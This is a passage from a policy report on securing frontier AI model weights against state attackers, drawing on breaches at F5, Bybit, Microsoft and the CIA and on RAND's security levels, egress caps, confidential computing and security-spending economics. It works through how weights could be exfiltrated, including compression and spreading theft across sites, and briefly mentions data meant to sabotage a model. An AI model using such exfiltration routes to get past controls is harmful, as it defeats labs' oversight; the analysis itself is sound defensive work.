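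| F5, 2025 | Source code, details of unfixed flaws | A state group, reportedly Chinese | F5's own software, left exposed | About 20 months | F5, by its own account | New keys and certificates, more than 40 flaws fixed |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency | North Korea's Lazarus Group | A supplier's developer | About two weeks at the supplier | Bybit, once the money had gone | The supplier rebuilt its systems |

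Much of the information on the Google, RSA and Microsoft attacks comes from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts. Google's analysts told the Board they had linked the Microsoft intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to the earlier attacks on Google and RSA. If they are right, one group has spent at least fourteen years seeking the secrets that control logins.

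The F5 intruders were the most patient. F5 makes equipment that directs and filters network traffic for large organisations, including 85 per cent of the Fortune 500. According to Claims Journal (2025), which cites people briefed by the company, the intruders got in during late 2023 because F5's staff had not followed the security advice F5 gives its customers. They then did almost nothing for more than a year. Logs are expensive to store, and many companies delete them after about a year, so an intruder who waits that long can still be there after the record of the break-in is gone. Unnamed sources blamed China, which called the claim groundless.

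A 20-month stay would defeat most egress limits. An intruder copying constantly at one megabyte a second could take about 52 terabytes in that time, or 26 copies of a 2-terabyte file. The lab would need a cap of about 39 kilobytes a second to make a single copy take that long. Real intruders rarely copy constantly, though, because that makes them easier to catch.

The F5 theft also gave the intruders material for other break-ins. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes the US cyber defence agency's warning that F5's source code could give the thief a technical advantage. F5 learned of the breach on 9 August and released fixes for more than 40 flaws in mid-October, The Stack reported. The thief therefore had at least two months to exploit any of those flaws that were in the stolen files before customers could install a fix. F5 said it knew of no attacks using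 them. Crowdfense's $100,000 price for a firewall exploit suggests what a list of such flaws could be worth. A lab that uses a breached supplier's products becomes cheaper to attack through no fault of its own.

The Bybit theft shows that attackers can get around two-party control by deceiving the people who approve requests. The cryptocurrency exchange kept the money in a "cold wallet", which released funds only when several authorised people signed. According to NCC Group, the attackers changed the web page on which the signers reviewed transfers, so that a request to hand over the whole wallet looked like a routine payment. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes an interim investigation which found that they had got in through a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the page. Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* adds that they worked during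 the developer's usual hours to avoid attention, and changed the page on 19 February, two days before the theft.

The earlier calculations for two-party control assumed that a thief needs two recruits, or one recruit and a careless colleague. At Bybit, the thief had no recruits and deceived every signer with one altered page. More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page. If a lab requires a second person to approve any copying of weights, it therefore has to show that person the request on a system that an intruder in the first person's account cannot alter.

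### The Microsoft signing key

When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider issues a token, a small piece of data that the mail server accepts in place of a password. The provider marks each token as genuine with a secret signing key. A thief who has the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords.

Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them at all after this process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active. Because of a separate mistake in the software that checked tokens, business and government mailboxes also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Storm-0558 could therefore open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the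 world.

The attackers used this power sparingly. In May and June 2023 they entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes they limited themselves to reduce the risk of detection.

The State Department detected the intrusion because it had paid for a premium Microsoft licence, which included a log of every access to a mailbox. Its security team had used that log to build an alarm called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alarm had been wrong before, and the activity it flagged in June could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The Commerce Department had no such licence. It learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week later and could not examine what the intruders had done,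 because Microsoft had not collected the log for customers without the licence.

Selling the log separately created an externality. The State Department paid for the licence and the analysts, but its discovery protected every other victim too. A customer who considers only its own benefit will often decide the log is not worth the price. Suppose each victim has a 5 per cent chance of both buying the log and watching it closely. The chance that at least one notices is about 68 per cent if the thieves attack 22 organisations, but only about 14 per cent if they attack three. The Board called on cloud companies to provide such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

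Nobody has established how the thieves got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. A victim's account of a breach can therefore be wrong for months, which is a reason to be cautious about F5's account too.

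The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, based partly on a comparison with competitors. After 2009, Google rebuilt its login system so that, where possible, it checks each token against a database of those it has issued, which would expose a forgery. Amazon's system ties each signed request to one specific action. Microsoft had known about the same threat for just as long. Incentives make its decision to stop replacing keys easy to understand, because customers complain about an outage within minutes, whereas an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it.

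Microsoft has since put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months into repairs through its Secure Future Initiative (SFI), according to its April 2025 progress report (Microsoft, 2025). By then it had moved its signing keys into dedicated hardware and was replacing them automatically, but it still described only the methods it suspected the thieves had used. More than two and a half years after the programme began, three objectives had reached their target and three more were close, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). In the programme's early months, a Russian intelligence service got into the email of Microsoft's senior staff and some of its source code.

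### The CIA's missing files

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA learned of the theft, its largest ever data loss, from that announcement. The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had taken the files in the spring of 2016. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

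The task force could only estimate that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the network where programmers built the tools had no monitoring of user activity. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the lower amount would take 24 minutes to copy and the higher amount just over three days.

It also lacked other basic protections. Users shared administrators' passwords, could copy files to removable drives without effective controls, and had indefinite access to old data. Most of the sensitive tools were open to people who did not need them. The CIA's ordinary office network had better safeguards, but the units that ran "mission systems" had won the freedom to manage their own by arguing that they needed speed and special functions. The task force described a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. AI labs face a similar temptation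 to exempt research systems from the rules that cover email, even though the research systems hold more valuable files.

The network had nevertheless passed its official security certification and complied with every CIA requirement of the time, so compliance was no evidence that the CIA would notice a theft. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of a publisher, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's mission systems.

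A folder on the network called Gold held the finished versions of all the tools and their source code, several terabytes in total. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it. The folder was better protected, its size made it harder to export, and WikiLeaks had been publishing older versions of tools when better ones were in Gold.

This is only slightly encouraging for a lab with multi-terabyte weights. The task force inferred what WikiLeaks had from what it had published, and WikiLeaks may have held material back. If the thief took anything close to 34 terabytes, a few more would not have been much of an obstacle, so the extra protection probably mattered more than the size. Size helps most when something limits the speed of copying or someone is watching.

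The public knows about these failings largely by accident. Prosecutors used the inquiry as evidence in court, and Sen. Ron Wyden then got a redacted copy from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The NSA has published nothing comparable about the Shadow Brokers.

### Secrets that seem to have stayed secret

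In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepts that states have many ways in but points out that some extremely valuable things appear to have stayed safe. His best example is the root keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. A thief with a root key could impersonate banks and email providers, yet these keys have secured online shopping and email for decades.

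Organizations usually protect a signing key with a hardware security module, a device that creates the key, stores it and signs with it internally, and is designed never to release it in readable form. The operators of the master key for the internet's address system also lock their modules in safes at two American sites. They use the modules about four times a year, in filmed ceremonies where at least three of seven appointed keyholders must take part. Nobody is known to have stolen that key since the ceremonies began in 2010.

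The lack of known thefts is stronger evidence that root keys haven't been stolen than that weights haven't. A stolen root key is useful mainly for making false certificates that other people's browsers will accept. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates unless a public log lists them, so a thief who used the key widely would leave a trail. A thief could run stolen weights in a private data centre without leaving one.

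Hardware can also protect a key from theft without preventing its misuse. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, and somebody used one of them to spy on the Gmail accounts of people in Iran. DigiNotar kept its keys in hardware modules, and the intruder probably never extracted them. The staff had apparently left the modules ready to sign, so the intruder only had to send requests to the modules.

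Brundage's other example is nuclear weapons, which nobody has stolen and used against a city, even though armies must keep them ready to fire. Governments have spent billions of dollars guarding them. But a warhead is a physical object, so its owner can check whether one is missing. Weights are more like the design of a warhead, which a thief can copy and leave in place. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Investigators did not identify him until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested a close copy.

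### How much weights resemble a signing key

Brundage compares weights with private keys because few people need direct access to either. A customer can get answers from a model without having the file, just as a website can get a signature without having the key. He thinks nearly all of a lab's researchers could work without the file too. But other features also protect the keys with the best security record, and weights share only some of those features.

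| Feature | Offline root key | Cloud provider's signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few hundred bytes | A few hundred bytes | About 2 terabytes for a trillion weights |
| Use | A few times a year | Constantly | Constantly |
| Copies | A few, in safes | A few, in online systems | Many groups of chips, often at several companies |
| Moves between machines | Almost never | Rarely | With every new deployment |
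| Can the owner cancel a stolen copy? | Yes, slowly | Yes, within days | No |
| Does using it reveal the theft? | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |

Weights are easier to protect in only one respect, which is their size. A 2,048-bit signing key is 256 bytes long, so it could leave in a quarter of a millisecond under an egress limit of one megabyte a second, and an intruder could even write it down. Brundage suggests inspecting every cable that leaves a data centre and letting through only approved kinds of requests and answers, up to a daily volume. This would not protect a key that fits in a single answer, but it could stop the theft of a file billions of times larger.

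A secret is much harder to protect when it is in constant use. Microsoft's key was as small as any root key, but the company could not lock it in a safe because it needed the key to log people in around the clock. The Board accepted that traditional hardware modules may not be practical at that scale, and recommended isolating keys and releasing them as little as possible. RSA had to keep copies of its customers' secret keys in order to supply them, so a thief who stole from one place could affect tens of millions of users. A lab has both problems, because its weights are always in use and it has to send copies to every data centre that runs the model.

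A hardware module also does very little, which makes it easier to secure. This fits Anderson's advice to keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check. But an inference server has to run large amounts of fast-changing software on many chips. For weights, the nearest equivalent to a hardware module is confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted except inside a protected area. Brundage, who favours it, conceded in 2025 that it did not yet work for full-sized production models and had not been tested enough against serious attackers.

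Even so, copying part of the arrangement would be worthwhile. If a lab could keep its weights inside the data centre, an intruder might still send the model forbidden requests, as the DigiNotar intruder did with the signing modules, but the lab could stop this by expelling the intruder. The break-in would do far less lasting harm than one in which the weights were stolen, because the lab has no way to stop the use of a stolen copy.

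### What eight breaches can prove

The table includes only breaches that succeeded, were detected and became public. Successful defences are rarely reported and undetected thefts never are, so the table is not a reliable guide to how often states succeed.

Suppose states make 1,000 serious attempts on well-guarded targets. If 5 per cent succeed and 80 per cent of those thefts become public, the public will hear of 40. If 50 per cent succeed and only 8 per cent of those thefts become public, the total is also 40. The number of known breaches alone is therefore not enough to determine whether defence nearly always works or fails half the time.

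However often such attacks succeed, the cases show that an organisation can be rich, expert and highly motivated and still lose its most important secrets. It can also pass its audits and not notice the loss for a year. Employing clever people who know what is at stake therefore does not guarantee that a lab is safe.

These cases also suggest how a theft of weights would come to light. Five of the eight thefts in the table were discovered in ways that would not expose a thief who took weights, ran them privately and never returned. The CIA learned of its loss from a WikiLeaks announcement, and the NSA's tools appeared online. The State Department noticed unusual activity in its mailboxes. FireEye found the SolarWinds operation because the attackers also broke into FireEye, and Bybit noticed that its money had disappeared. That leaves three thefts, those from Google, RSA and F5. The share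 among all thefts is probably lower, because the table omits thefts that nobody noticed. A lab that watches closely for large transfers could do better, since none of the other five victims is known to have had an effective alarm on the asset itself.

Inquiries found that Microsoft had forgotten an old key, F5 had ignored its own advice and the CIA had shared passwords. These facts are less disputed than whether a lab that avoids such mistakes would be safe. Attackers choose the easiest way in, so these cases may reveal the victims' worst weaknesses rather than the attackers' best methods. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, supports this more pessimistic reading. Iran had kept the plant's control systems off the internet, but the United States and Israel got the worm in anyway. Brundage says the operation reportedly cost about a billion dollars, which is the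 ceiling for OC5. Avoiding basic mistakes probably matters a great deal against a cheaper OC4 operation.

Hindsight makes this harder to judge, because investigators who search a breached company for errors will find some, and an unbreached company might have just as many. The Board reduced this problem by asking other cloud providers about their security practices, and found that they had controls Microsoft lacked. The group that attacked Google, one of those providers, in 2009 kept looking for login secrets, but no comparable theft from Google has become public since it rebuilt its systems. Google may have missed one, but anyone using a forged token has to present it to Google's own servers, where the new checks might detect it.

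Google also had years to make those changes after a theft that it could detect, limit and recover from. A lab can no longer protect a model once its weights are stolen. Other labs might learn from the theft if they heard the details, but the Board that investigated Microsoft depended on the company's cooperation, and the US government dismissed all of the Board's members in January 2025.

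## What would protection against states cost a lab?

Protecting weights against a state would cost a frontier lab money, but slower work would probably be the greater burden. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a US national programme by Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, gives one of the few estimates in dollars. It puts full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars. Large AI data centres cost that much anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much of the money would go to security.

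### What SL4 and SL5 add to SL3

At SL3 a lab already keeps its weights in a few central places and strictly limits who can copy them. It also has two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. RAND asks for four such layers at SL4 and eight at SL5, because states have many zero-days. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of breaking each layer would have a 9 per cent chance of breaking all of two layers, a 0.8 per cent chance with four and a less than 0.01 per cent chance with eight. This works only if the layers are independent, so no single administrator should be able to switch off all eight.

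The table gives the main additions in the 2024 benchmarks.

| Area | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | A separate room for the lab's machines, guards on every route in, no phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards, nobody alone with the system, frequent searches for planted devices |
| Chips | Hardware that keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected area | Sealed devices that can run a model but can't output its weights |
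| Networks | A cap on outgoing data, enforced by hardware | No outside connection, except for models in production use |
| Software supply | Only applications that have passed a thorough review | Software written by the lab or by an extremely trusted source |
| Staff | A security team of about 100, at least ten with direct experience of state hackers | Physical protection for executives and people with sensitive access |

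The buildings have to contain radio signals as well as keep out intruders. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals from which a nearby spy can sometimes reconstruct data. Thiergart and colleagues therefore base their SL5 buildings on the US rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Inside, the machines that hold weights sit in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

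Running such a building is also harder. Hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. At SL5, every repair would require two cleared people to be present. If a site had ten failures a day and each took two hours to fix, repairs would take 40 hours of cleared staff time a day instead of 20. An outside technician would also need an escort.

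Reviewing software takes a lot of labour. Nevo notes that a leading lab's code can have billions of lines. At an assumed 1,000 lines a day, one billion lines would take more than 4,000 person-years to review, but one million would take only about four. A thorough review is therefore practical only if very little software can touch the weights, which was Anderson's advice in 2001. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass such a review, because they depend on so many other packages, and expects that securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort.

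Labs can't yet buy everything on the list. Thiergart and colleagues also want labs to screen all incoming data, including training data, for content designed to sabotage a model or turn it against its owner. They concede that no available method does this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

The larger security team needed for SL4 may not add much expense. SL3 already calls for at least two dozen security staff or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is more. A lab with 5,000 employees would need 250 at SL3, well over the 100 that SL4 requires. At $500,000 each, those 250 would cost $125 million a year. It is harder to find ten people who have defended against state hackers or been state hackers themselves. Vetting adds delay, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that a private company can vet staff well enough without government help.

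### Encrypting weights while they are in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read. The chip first sends a signed report of its identity and the software it is running. If the report matches what the lab expects, the lab releases the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described this as a way to run a model on a cloud company's machines without trusting the company with the weights.

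The experts RAND consulted disagreed about a lot, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. It also seems to take fairly little computing time. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, its security check usually happens once, when the system starts, so the check doesn't slow down individual requests, though sending work to the chip securely can slow them down. If confidential computing made each chip 5 per cent less productive, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on inference would need to spend about $530 million more to produce the same number of answers.

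The bigger problem is that the chips on sale lack some of the security features needed. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to help keep their memory private, and that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. A state that recruits a data-centre technician could attempt such an attack. Chip designers have to add the missing features before manufacturing starts, which takes years.

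VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18 per cent of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57 per cent were piloting it. This suggests that ordinary businesses find it practical, but it is weak evidence of how well the technology would stop a state from stealing a model spread over dozens of chips.

### Capping the data that leaves

An egress limit is useful because it works even if every other defense has failed. Thiergart and colleagues put the limit in hardware at the edge of what they call a weight enclave, an isolated group of machines with direct access to the weights. An intruder who controls every computer inside still can't send data out faster than the limit allows.

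The table shows how long copying a 2-terabyte file would take at three speeds, and how many customers could receive text at once at each speed. The customer counts are based on four bytes per token and 50 tokens a second for each customer. The slowest speed is the cap RAND suggests for SL4, at which no more than 5 per cent of the file's size can leave in a year.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Customers served at once |
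|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 625,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 6,250 |
| 25 kilobits per second (5 per cent a year) | 20 years | 16 |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found with a small open model that a thief can compress weights more than 16-fold. At the 10-megabit limit, that would cut the time needed to steal the weights from 18.5 days to little more than one. At the 5 per cent cap, stealing the compressed copy would still take 15 months. To bring the time back up to 18.5 days, a lab would have to lower the 10-megabit limit to about 0.6 megabits per second, enough for only 390 customers. RAND had advised labs to set their limits as though the file were at least ten times smaller, and preferably more.

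RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought a lab could impose them without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very damaging. The harm depends largely on what the lab sells. Text takes up little space, and compressing it would let the lab serve several times as many customers as the table shows. High-definition video needs about 5 megabits per second, so a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry only two streams.

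For SL3, RAND suggests that approved researchers could run their own code on the weights and take out 1 gigabyte of results a month. That is plenty for text and charts, but someone studying a model's internal workings may want to record every intermediate value the model computes. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte values per layer, each token produces 2 megabytes, so the monthly allowance would cover 500 tokens, or about a page of text.

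Researchers could analyse the recordings inside the enclave and take out only the findings. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this, but they would also ban interactive programming there and require all code to be tested and signed before it runs. If each approval took a day and an experiment needed ten revisions, the researcher would lose two working weeks.

The limit could also prevent a lab from training one model across several sites. Such training constantly sends large updates between machines, and the draft standard prohibits direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Anything too big for the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some forms of training could work with one exchange of drives a day, but admit that their rule may make training across sites infeasible.

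### What the estimates leave out

| Cost | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Money | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 sites (Nevo) |
| Preparation | Two to three years for a national programme (Nevo) |
| Delay to code changes | At least 24 hours for code that controls access to weights, at SL4 (RAND) |
| Lost computing efficiency | None from Nevo, RAND or Thiergart and colleagues |
| Lost researcher time | None from Nevo, RAND or Thiergart and colleagues |

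The two missing figures could easily exceed the others. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on research, including chips, and new security rules make that research 10 per cent less productive. The lab would lose $2 billion worth of research a year, 16 times the cost of the 250 security staff. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration, and their estimates of both the costs and the benefits varied widely.

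### Building it in or adding it later

A lab can hire guards or tighten access rules fairly quickly, but shielded buildings and redesigned chips take years. Thiergart and colleagues therefore focused the first version of their standard on the slow items, so that a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding it was necessary. They want this to be possible by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, describing the same project in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives the target as three to six months and warns that on the current path labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

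A simple example shows when early preparation saves money. Suppose a $10 billion data centre costs 10 per cent more if the lab builds it ready for SL5, and a lab that skips this step would have to build a second one if SL5 became necessary. Preparing adds $1 billion in every case, while not preparing adds $11 billion if SL5 becomes necessary, since the second data centre must also be ready for it. Preparing is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 9 per cent. That threshold would rise to about 33 per cent if engineers could convert the original building for $3 billion, and it would also rise if the lab had a good use for two data centres. The example leaves out delay, which might leave an unprepared lab for two years with a model worth stealing and nowhere safe to keep it.

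Conversion may not work well. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) sets out a plan for an AI data centre that could withstand a state, and concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose design has limited benefit. Comer and Young started from what the data centre had to do and removed every feature it did not need. The result has fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, and its users have to tolerate delays and interruptions.

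RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a similar building for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as designed.

RAND says labs could build such a site now with proven technology, whereas its 2024 report considered SL5 impossible at the time. The new claim is narrower because the building runs trained models under tight restrictions, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. The site is also still a design, and RAND's next step is detailed engineering and a prototype, which could reveal problems.

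### Internal models and public services

SL5 is much easier to imagine for a model used only inside the lab. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers only this case. The lab could keep the weights in one building with no internet connection. Its researchers, or AI agents working for them, would use the model over an isolated internal network.

Even a tight egress limit would allow a lot of work. A 10-megabit connection can carry about 27 billion tokens a day, the full output of 2,700 AI agents producing 10 million tokens each. Much of that output is the model's reasoning, which the lab could delete before it leaves the enclave. If only a tenth of the tokens had to leave, the same connection would support 27,000 agents. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the protected model could write only a general plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave could carry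 out.

The lab would give up the income from selling that model, though it could still sell others. This loss might be acceptable for a model that automates AI research, since much of its value would come from the lab's own use. The loss would be much greater for a model the lab built to sell.

A public model usually runs in other companies' buildings as well. RAND suspected in 2024 that even SL4's isolated storage was impossible with standard cloud services, although a cloud company might provide something more specialised. At a minimum, the lab would need a room at each site with no other customer's machines in it, which would cost far more at fifty sites than at one.

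Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that leading labs also use chips from several makers, each with its own security design, and that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. A lab could restrict its best model to the most secure chips, but it would then have fewer chips for serving customers.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. According to a law firm's summary of the NIST draft, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft divides security duties in shared data centres between the operator, the tenants and the model's owner, with most of the emphasis on the operator. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to other work, so a lab that followed it would still lack a complete plan for stopping a state.

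More sites also weaken egress limits. Suppose a lab serves a model from 100 sites, each with the 5 per cent cap. Together they could send out five times the size of the file in a year. An attacker inside all of them could take a different part from each and have a full copy in 73 days, or in less than five days with 16-fold compression. One flaw in software that all the sites share might be enough to let an attacker into every one.

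An advantage of public services is that customers may help pay for security. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, argues that the hardware that hides customers' requests from a cloud company can also protect the weights. A bank that pays extra for privacy would then cover part of the cost of weight security. But it wouldn't pay for armed guards or shielded walls unless it feared the same attackers as the lab.

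### Would it cripple the lab?

Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomer" for people who think labs can't protect their systems from states, or could do so only by slowing research so much that the effort would be pointless. He takes the second worry seriously. Labs are only months ahead of their closest competitors, and employees complain even about ordinary measures such as using a company phone. Strict rules could drive researchers to a rival or out of the country, and the lab would lose the advantage it was trying to protect.

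How serious this is depends on the size of the slowdown. Brundage gives 50 per cent as an example of a slowdown no company could accept. With that slowdown, a lab with a three-month lead over an otherwise equally fast rival would lose the lead in six months. With a 5 per cent slowdown, the lead would last five years. Theft could end it immediately, so a lab that expected to be robbed within a year or two might accept the smaller slowdown to protect its own position. Labs may still decide against such protection, because some of the benefit goes to others.

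Brundage expects that keeping most training methods secret would cost too much, so he would concentrate protection on the weights, which are too big to memorise and which few employees need to access. A lab could also reserve the strictest protection for its few most sensitive models.

Compression weakens the argument from size but doesn't defeat it. Even after 16-fold compression, the file in the example is 125 gigabytes, still far more than a text service for a few hundred people needs to send in a day. RAND and Thiergart et al. both acknowledge that egress limits would stop working if a much smaller model became dangerous or valuable enough to steal.

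Nevo responds to the worry about speed by arguing that governments and companies could develop security tools now, without imposing them on today's researchers. They could design better chips, test secure buildings and find ways to check software. Labs would adopt the tools only if a model became important enough. Brundage adds that labs could share the cost of this work, and that security tools often become cheaper and easier to use with experience. Single sign-on, which lets employees reach many systems with one login, improved security and saved them time.

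These replies are convincing for a finished model that a lab uses internally. They are weaker for research that needs the weights and for a service with millions of customers. They also don't satisfy the most pessimistic of RAND's experts, who thought no system could much hinder a top-priority state operation. Others thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, so expert opinion alone can't settle how much protection a lab's spending would buy.

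Nevo proposes small pilot sites before anyone builds at full scale. Government teams could attack these sites with zero-days, physical break-ins and borrowed employee credentials, as Nevo wants them to do regularly to important AI systems. Such attacks would provide much better evidence than a survey of experts. But the pilots would run finished models and wouldn't do the main training of new ones, so they would give little idea of how much SL5 slows building the next model.

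## Why might labs spend too little on security?

A lab that correctly calculates its own losses and spends what suits it best can still protect its weights far less than the public would want. The Gordon–Loeb model, from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), is a standard way to work out how much an organisation should spend on protecting something, and it gives an idea of how large that gap could be.

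### How much should a company spend?

Suppose a theft would cost a company *L*, and the chance of a theft is *v* if the company adds nothing to its existing security. Spending *z* lowers that chance to *S*(*z*, *v*). The expected loss falls from *vL* to *S*(*z*, *v*) × *L*, so the net benefit of the spending is

(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

The best *z* is the point where one more dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. If *S′* is the change in the chance of theft per extra dollar (a negative number), the condition is −*S′* × *L* = 1. Suppose a theft would cost $5 billion. If the next $1 million of security cuts the chance of theft by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $5 million of expected loss and is worth buying. Once another $1 million cuts the chance by only 0.02 points, it prevents $1 million of expected loss, and the company should stop. If even the first dollar prevents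 less than a dollar of expected loss, the company should spend nothing.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about *S*. First, an asset that nobody could steal stays safe whatever the company spends. Second, if the company spends nothing, the chance of theft stays at *v*. Third, more spending always lowers that chance, but by less and less, and never quite to zero. They also assume that the company cares only about its average outcome, that it faces one threat whose frequency it can't change, and that new security has no fixed costs.

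### Where the 37 per cent rule comes from

Under these assumptions, a company should never spend as much as *vL*, because no security measure can save more than the whole expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of *S*, the optimal spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss.

The simplest member of the first family is *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1), where α measures how well spending works. The condition above then gives

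*z* = (√(α*vL*) − 1)/α

As a share of *vL*, this peaks at 25 per cent, when α*vL* is 4. Raising the bracket in *S* to higher powers moves the peak up towards 37 per cent, which it never reaches.

According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), other researchers later proved the rule for every *S* that is log-convex in *z*, meaning that each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. For the proof, let *r* be the proportional cut from the last dollar spent. At the best *z*, that dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss, so *r* × *SL* = 1 and the remaining expected loss, *SL*, is 1/*r*. Each earlier dollar cut the risk by at least the same proportion, so the original expected loss *vL* was at least *e*^(*rz*)/*r*. Spending is therefore at most *rz* × *e*^(−*rz*) of the original expected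 loss, a fraction that never exceeds 1/*e*.

The rule can fail when later dollars cut the remaining risk by a larger percentage than earlier ones. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson used the function *S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, in which spending *b* removes all the risk. As *k* falls towards 2, the best level of spending rises towards 50 per cent of the expected loss. With a small change at high levels of spending, the function meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions and the result still holds. If *S* is allowed to be slightly less smooth than they required, *k* can fall towards 1 and the best level of spending approaches 100 per cent. Each dollar then removes almost the same amount of risk, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all the others are too. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with earlier counterexamples, which departed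 further from the original assumptions.

The 37 per cent rule is therefore a doubtful ceiling on spending to protect model weights. Much of the protection against states requires large projects, such as shielded buildings and redesigned chips, that are of little use if only half completed. Gordon and Loeb accept that fixed costs would raise the share of the average loss worth spending on security. They also say that their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, since people will usually pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. Applying the rule to the public's loss from a stolen model probably gives too low a figure.

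### The lab's loss and everyone's loss

The US president's Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead rational private companies to underinvest in cybersecurity. The Gordon–Loeb formula can quantify this underinvestment. Suppose the chance of theft is 30 per cent without extra spending and α is 1 per $50 million, so that the first $50 million halves the risk. Both inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a lab.

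If a theft would cost the lab $5 billion, α*vL* is 30. Its square root is about 5.48, so the lab should spend 4.48 × $50 million, or about $224 million, which leaves a 5.5 per cent chance of theft. If the theft would cost everyone, including the lab, a total of $100 billion, α*vL* is 600. The best level of spending is then about $1.17 billion, which leaves a 1.2 per cent chance.

Raising spending from the first amount to the second would cost the lab about $950 million. It would reduce the public's expected loss by about $4.3 billion, but the lab's share of that reduction is only about $213 million, so a lab that refused to spend the extra money would be acting in its own interest.

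The gap depends heavily on how much security costs. The next table uses the same losses and 30 per cent starting risk, but varies the spending needed to halve the risk.

| Spending that halves the risk | Best for the lab ($5 billion loss) | Best for everyone ($100 billion loss) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $224 million, leaving 5.5% | $1.17 billion, leaving 1.2% |
| $500 million | $366 million, leaving 17% | $3.4 billion, leaving 3.9% |
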